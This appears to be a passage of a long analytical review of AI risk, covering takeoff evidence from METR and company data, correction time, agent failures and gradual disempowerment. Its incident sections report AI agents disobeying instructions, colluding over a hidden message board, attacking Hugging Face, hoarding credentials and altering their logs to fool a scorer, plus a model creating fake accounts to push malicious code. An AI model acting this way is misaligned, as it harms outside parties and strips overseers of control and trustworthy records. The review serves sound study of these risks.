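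Doubling times would shorten at the start of a takeoff, but two rates are too few to show a continuing trend. METR had earlier compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve the feedback model gives when a exceeds b. Growth has since sped up, which might be the start of a hyperbola or a switch to a steeper exponential. Companies could have caused such a switch by, for example, shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, but they can't keep doing that once reinforcement learning already uses most of their computing power.

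Time horizons also don't convert to the feedback model's S at a fixed rate. Past a certain length, tasks might require few new skills, so a small improvement in software would greatly extend the horizon.

The tasks with the clearest results are also the easiest to train on, because a program can check the answers. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress in AI research comes to depend on this kind of judgement, such as choosing which direction to explore, gains in coding will speed it up less than one would expect from the time horizons.

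### Measurements inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Time horizons show how fast models are improving but not why. METR looked for the cause in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

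The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as also finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to prevent more progress in the next 12 months, though METR said it was not confident of this.

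*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. So Anthropic may have sped up more than the field as a whole, partly by catching up with its rivals. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

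Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

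Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Anthropic's S-1 securities filing at first said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra interpreted METR's assessment as meaning that it already had. In its amended filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

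OpenAI published more data and reached a milder conclusion, finding only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
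|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Taken at face value, this means the length of task they completed at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

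Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same company's data against forecasts of an imminent takeoff. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete successfully 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some difference is expected because METR's human testers are new to each task, while a company's researchers already know the project and work faster. Naam argues that this explains at most a tenfold gap, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. High reliability matters for a takeoff because an AI that does research alone has nobody to catch its mistakes, whereas one that assists people can save them a lot of time even with a 46% success rate.

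METR's assessment nevertheless led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Mother Jones quotes *AI 2027* lead author Daniel Kokotajlo as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating that outcome as the baseline.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

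Doubling the pace of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in research effort. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, describes capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If each used to contribute half of the growth and training compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast as before for capability to grow twice as fast. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

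Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then speeding up software progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, up to 12, in informal polls. But METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company.

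Karthik Tadepalli suggests that experiments account for more of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

By this formula, increasing labour alone tenfold makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only about half of the increase. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy them more computing power for experiments, and he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments are a separate use of compute. However, he infers the purchases from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see the figures that would confirm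 them.

This affects whether the acceleration will continue. With experiment compute fixed, a in the feedback model is 0.55, so a takeoff requires b to be below 0.55. If a company could increase its computing power as fast as its software improved, b would only have to be below 1. But chip factories take years to build, and governments can count and restrict chips more easily than ideas.

Greenblatt's formula is also fairly generous to AI, because it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Suppose instead that a project is 60% thinking and coding and 40% waiting for experiments, and that neither can replace the other. Making the thinking and coding ten times faster then makes the project about 2.2 times faster, and making them instantaneous raises that only to 2.5. A company could therefore report huge gains in individual productivity and a doubling of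 progress shortly before reaching that limit.

Statistics on code do not show which description is right. In a July note, METR (2026) showed that an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced fits two situations. Coding might have become at least 23 times faster while other work became the bottleneck, so that more code was of little use, or coding might have sped up less, with each extra piece of code being more useful.

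### Harder ideas and physical limits

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) collects objections to the intelligence explosion, including that ideas get harder to find. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

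The example is weaker evidence against accelerating progress than it looks. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period. In the feedback model, steady growth at those rates implies that b is about a fifth of a. If better chips had supplied proportionally more research effort, chip progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. For AI software, nobody has measured the two exponents well enough to rule out either a speedup or a slowdown.

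A METR experiment gives some idea of how hard it can be to improve a mature system. Volunteers had competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to cut it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two cut the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. Those two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are no longer the strongest, so the comparison may already be out of date.

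Thorstad also doubts that better inputs produce proportionally more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. If research effort rose only with the logarithm of S, growth would eventually slow for any b above zero, so this objection is more serious than the objection that ideas get harder to find.

How fast capability appears to grow depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. Chess players are usually rated in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Better software also allows more copies to run at once, which adds to research effort even if no single copy gets cleverer. But a thousand copies may not find an idea that needs a cleverer researcher.

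Limits on energy, chips and the speed of experiments will eventually stop any takeoff. This weakens claim 4 only if the takeoff stops before AI becomes too capable for people to correct, and physical limits on computing do not guarantee that it will.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider economy to slow AI down. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them, and hospitals, courts and building firms will not reorganise for AI in a year. This is a good reason to expect AI to change most people's work slowly, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI itself, since a software company can use a new model the day it is ready.

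Growth in AI capability still depends on adoption, because customers pay for the computers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. If revenue growth falters, so will spending on computing power. Slow adoption also protects people more directly, because a system that needs them to run its power stations and repair its machines would lose a great deal by harming them, however quickly its software had improved.

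### Correction without a takeoff

Claim 4 compares how fast AI capability grows with how fast people can correct it. A takeoff could leave people behind, but so could slower growth. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand and stop them. They acknowledge that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement. A widening gap can be harmless if the safeguards started with a large margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Even a system that doesn't surpass people at everything can be hard to control if enough important decisions depend on it.

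If people need a fixed correction time to notice a fault, agree on its cause and repair it, task horizons grow in that time by a factor of 2^(correction time / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Growth during a one-month correction | Growth during a one-year correction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run trend) | 1.1-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 1.2-fold | 10-fold |
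| 1 month (a hypothetical takeoff) | 2-fold | about 4,100-fold |

Corrections that take a month would keep up fairly well with the present growth in AI capability. If they take a year, the models in use by the end could be very different from those in which people found the fault, even without a takeoff. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* makes the related point that when new models arrive faster, there is less time to check each one before it helps build the next.

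Recent experience suggests that some corrections will be slow, because people outside a company can hardly correct a problem whose size they learn about months later. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and judged that it understated the acceleration already under way. The public learned this in November, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in. Mother Jones points out that such access still depends on company policy.

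AI could speed up correction as well as capability. OpenAI's researchers are also spending more of their own time on safety and alignment, with documented work up 77% between January and September. But AI may help less with safety research than with making models more capable, because capability research can often use tasks whose answers a program can check, while safety research has to find faults that no existing test detects. Designing new evaluations is central to safety research, and METR's staff found none of the models' work on that task useful.

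Slower growth would give people more attempts, as LeCun expects, and let them learn from failures while the systems are still weak. Claim 4 would then hold only if people kept failing to act on what they learned, perhaps because competitors were pressing ahead or because they had come to depend on the systems. A slow loss of human influence could weaken correction further. Concealment would also remove much of the benefit of slow growth, because a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist will produce few failures to learn from while it is weak.

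## How current systems behave when given a narrow task

Researchers can already study quite a few failures by current AI agents, some in small experiments and some on other people's computers. None of these failures amounts to the whole worst case, so it is more useful to compare them with the argument's individual claims.

### Two needs at once

Living things generally need to keep quantities such as body temperature near a target instead of maximizing them. Biologists call this *homeostasis*. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could do something similar over a long series of simple decisions. It put two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through four kinds of task, with ten trials of each and 100 steps per trial. At each step, the model received a few numbers and its latest rewards, then replied with how much to consume. In tasks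 with a target, overshooting or undershooting it lowered the reward.

Both models largely succeeded when they had a single target. When they harvested a renewable resource, one took too little and the other somewhat too much, but never used it up. They did much worse with two targets, or with two goods that each brought diminishing returns. They often balanced the two for a while, then put nearly everything into one.

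| Run | When it went wrong | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two needs with targets | Consumption began to climb steadily at step 31 | Second need 10,978 units above its target |
| GPT-4o mini, two needs with targets | Overconsumption began at step 42 | Second need 227 units above its target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two goods, ten units to share out per step | First good got all ten units from step 11 | 1,076 units of the first good, 154 of the second |
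| GPT-4o mini, same task with a hint to keep a balance | Second good got all ten units from step 6 | 125 units of the first good, 1,105 of the second |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate the failures. Other trials went well to the end, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. The harm also depends on how the two goods combine. If welfare is the sum of the square roots of their totals, the Claude run scores 45.2 and an even split scores 49.6, so neglecting one good for 90 steps lowers welfare by about 9%.

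The researchers compare the models to runaway optimisers, but the first run is an odd example of maximising because the model lost reward as it consumed more. It also kept the other need within ten units of its target in the published steps. The model took 15 units, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325 in one step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest self-imitation as one explanation, since a program trained to continue text might well follow 15, 20, 25 with 30. Another is that reinforcement learning leaves models with a default assumption that more is better, and that they fall back on it when confused. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, and only the second would give much support to claim 1, that advanced AI will have a narrow objective.

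Models also fail in other ways on long tasks. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) cites a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, with no clear link to its memory filling up. The paper also cites a slot-machine experiment in which models went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their bet sizes. Current agents can complete work that takes a skilled person a day, so they probably lose track of two numbers less easily. The older results are better evidence of what such failures look like than of how common they are now.

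### Shortcuts to a reward

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, studies instrumental convergence, the idea behind claim 3. They compared models trained directly by reinforcement, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers, expecting the first group to pursue unintended means more often. In some early experiments, a model told to make money pursued other objectives, such as copying itself. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this sort of step, but a model that proposes copying itself in a test may be unable to do it, or may be repeating a familiar story about AI.

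A narrow reward can also change behaviour outside the task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent, and afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, including one about dividing money with a stranger. This spread is not inevitable. Anthropic trained Hacker Opus, a version of Claude, on tasks that rewarded cheating, and its bad behaviour mostly stayed within graded work.

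When a task has a loophole, models often find it without being told to look. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in flaws, such as a proxy measure that a model could inflate or a score it could tamper with. Models often learned to exploit these flaws.

Developers have long known about reward hacking. About ten years ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares that agent with a recent one whose task was to recreate a software package. The recent agent found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, it considered in its written reasoning whether copying was allowed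 before doing it.

OpenAI found that this more elaborate cheating became more common during one training run, and that the training reinforced it. The run contributed to a research model that later caused a much more serious incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from known flaws in real programs. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

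Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

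Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked the company mainly to find out how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. The agents could already produce correct flags by cheating, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They were trying to get around that check, but OpenAI's version didn't have it, so the attack gained them no points.

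Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

A benchmark that counts only successes gives a model no credit for recognising that a task is impossible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the benchmark's designers as finding that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the model it replaced. Giving up would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a developer comparing scores would see it as a weakness.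 OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken.

### Whether the agents did as they were told

Some experts rejected the idea that the system had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, agreed that the model had not developed malicious goals of its own, but thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

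Woodward was speaking in July, before METR's investigators had seen the instructions. These told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents disobeyed, discussing the restriction at length and working hard to evade it. Woodward's remark about motive is better supported. The agents seem to have wanted a passing score, and the worst case has never required a more sinister motive. Researchers disagree about whether to call such an event an accident.

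The incident also gives some support to claim 3, that a system will gather resources and resist correction. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these would be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to value these things. OpenAI thinks the cooperation began as a habit from training in which agents worked together legitimately, so some of it may not have come from reasoning about goals.

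Other behaviour fits less well with a single narrow aim. Some agents ran experiments for the group that risked ruining their own tasks. A system that pursued only its own score would have no reason to do this, unless it thought its score was already lost, as many recruits did. One agent stopped because it was about to do unauthorised harm to a real system, but resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go. A few refused to join, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

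At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in altering the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records contained altered entries. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were all small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but the same skill would make it harder for people to correct a system, whatever its purpose. However, the attack faded after a large share of the agents' runs, including those of its main coordinators, ended on 12 July. A system that had secured its own survival would not have stopped so easily.

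The records behind these findings were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

### Safeguards and delays

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also ran the evaluation without the standing instructions and automatic reviews used in its public products, and without its system for monitoring models' written reasoning. OpenAI later found that restoring the ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tasks. It also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

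This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about large numbers of agents. If one agent in ten would attack without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in a thousand, or 20 among 20,000 agents. Even a few could matter, since a single agent started the main message board.

People were also slow to connect the warning signs. One OpenAI team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. In early July, staff dealing with an outage rebuilt the affected service and accidentally wiped an earlier message board. Their leaders did not know what the agents had been using it for. Agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first signs.

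Safeguards also hindered the victim. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves.

The damage was nevertheless limited and repairable. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, but the company found no changes to its public models. OpenAI locked the research model away and delayed its largest training runs. This is roughly how LeCun expects AI failures to go. People could correct the failure because the agents still depended on computers that their developer could switch off and had left a long written record of what they were doing.

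### Fake accounts and a real programmer

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the similar task of retrieving a flag from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI says it did no real-world harm.

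UK AISI deliberately made the test conditions permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains. AISI also had not told the models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). So, unlike OpenAI's agents, the model had not escaped from anything. The main question is whether it knew that the maintainer was real.

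Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to answer this by replaying the situation in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. It often answered that attacking would harm real people, but it also often attacked when allowed to continue from the same situation. Adding a statement that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the attack rate.

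In its reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were part of the simulation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that it never made the opposite mistake of arguing badly that a target was real. AISI called this motivated reasoning. If honest mistakes were equally likely in both directions, ten mistakes would all favour "simulated" only about once in a thousand times. But an honest model might also lean towards "simulated", because nearly everyone a model meets in a test really is simulated. That tendency does not explain why the model attacked in situations where, when asked, it said the harm would be real.

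That inconsistency matters for the common-sense objection, which holds that a capable system would understand what people want and therefore avoid harmful shortcuts. Mythos 5 understood enough to give the right answer when asked, but that understanding often failed to stop it when it was working towards the flag.

Models differ a great deal in how often they behave this way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. So the task and the missing safeguards cannot fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

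According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily limited to hacking tests. Newer Claude models attacked less often. The two organisations disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains most of the improvement, the newer models might behave worse in real work than the replays imply.

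*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as bad. That is about one such incident per 120 million transcripts, but this rate is a poor guide to how often models misbehave when they have the chance, because most of the transcripts probably offered no real system to attack.

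### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky imagined a machine that would take over the Earth's resources to build computers for settling the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, AI helped prove the hypothesis without any machine taking over resources.

This counts against a simple reading of the story, in which any system able to solve such a problem would also try to conquer the world to do it. Systems gained the mathematical ability well before any ability to seize the planet. Developers could also use that mathematical ability by giving a system a task, without building a machine that permanently cared about this one theorem above everything else.

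Minsky's worry was about a far more capable machine, though, and good behavior by current systems is weak evidence about how such a machine would act. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be one that would never seize resources or one that would seize them once it expected to succeed. While the second kind is too weak to succeed, it will also behave well, say 95% of the time. Seeing good behavior then lowers the probability of the second kind only from 50% to about 49%. Good behavior is much stronger evidence against a reckless system that grabs whatever it can reach. If such a system would have behaved well only 20% of the time, its probability falls from 50% to about 17%.

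The Riemann hypothesis also turned out to have a proof that AI could help find. A system that can reach its goal by doing mathematics has little to gain from stealing computers, and once it has a proof that others can check, more computing power adds almost nothing. OpenAI's agents behaved worst on tasks they could not solve by permitted means, and they did take over other people's computers. A closer test of Minsky's story would be to have a very capable system work for months on a famous problem it cannot solve, and reward it only for a solution.

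## How love, art and other goods could be displaced without a takeover

AI agents can contribute to the loss of what people value while doing exactly what their owners ask, if millions of owners ask them to do things that people used to do for one another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way, even if no system seized power and AI improved only in small steps. This route doesn't require the resistance in claim 3, but the loss would still have to last, as in claim 5.

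### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because none of the three systems could run without them. A café sells coffee that workers can afford because workers are its customers, and they have money because employers need their labour. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, most of that pay would stop, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

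Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and automated its police would risk less by ignoring the public, even if it still held elections.

Songs, customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. This limit on harmful culture weakens once AI systems write, select and spread much of what people read. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar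 behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it is a piece of culture that survives partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

Competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI. Suppose one company keeps people in charge and grows by 5% a year, while an equally large rival hands its decisions to AI and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the first company is more than four times its original size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from a half to a fifth. People can lose influence over the economy in this way without anyone deciding that they should. Governments face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

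Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state rescues people from a bad economy, or a healthy culture restrains a bad state, the problem can move elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their living just as it stops depending on their taxes. If it protects the public from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people may say and read. The companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their gains on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

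### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 5%. People can then buy about five times as much as before. They may be prosperous, but they can no longer direct most of the economy towards ends they choose. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

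Relative disempowerment can become absolute when the supply of a good does not grow with the economy. If people's share of all spending falls to a twentieth, and people and machines spend the same fraction of their money on land, people who once held all the land can afford only a twentieth of it. Food and housing need land and energy, so people might have plenty of entertainment and still struggle to pay for a home.

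Early prosperity would not be much reassurance. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People could then live on what they own, but ownership does not guarantee influence. English landowners, for example, started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

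### Profit, engagement and output as narrow objectives

On this slower route, the narrow objective can belong to an institution instead of a machine. A company's profit depends on what customers pay for, a platform's engagement figures measure the time people spend on it, and a country's economic output includes friendship only through the spending it leads to. Institutions already do people some harm by pursuing these proxies, and AI lets them optimise for them harder, for example by testing thousands of versions of a product to learn which one people find hardest to stop using.

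Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, compares this with scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, a case she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Foresters who wanted more timber planted trees at regular intervals and cleared away the bushes, fruit and undergrowth that their accounts left out. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. Several generations passed before it became clear that the soil was deteriorating and that the uniform forests were vulnerable to storms and disease. Foresters then had to add fertiliser and bring back birds and insects. The delay matters because the method would have looked like a success in its first decades.

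In the earlier four-goods example, love was safe if it depended on people's free evenings and the machine could not use them. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, can use those evenings. Its maker earns nothing from an evening a user spends with friends, so it has a reason to keep the user talking.

### What companions do to loneliness

Experiments disagree on whether these incentives are already displacing human relationships. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person. In their week-long test, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness every day, according to To Vima. Companions reduced loneliness more than the control conditions did.

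In a less encouraging two-week study, researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot worked no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.

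Both findings could be right. A conversation may relieve loneliness that day but not two weeks later, and a student who texts a classmate gains someone to sit with at lunch. The results may also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared talking daily to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, for three weeks with playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the study's 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

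The largest of these experiments, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the chatbot's personality. The researchers altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

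Attachment did not fade in the same way. People felt sadder about ending conversations as the weeks went on, especially with the warm versions, which also made them more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce this pattern in one extra person out of every 23.

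The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. That is evidence against rapid displacement, at least from five to ten minutes of conversation a day. But the result also shows how a narrow measure could mislead a developer, because companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where the warm versions have their greatest advantage. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

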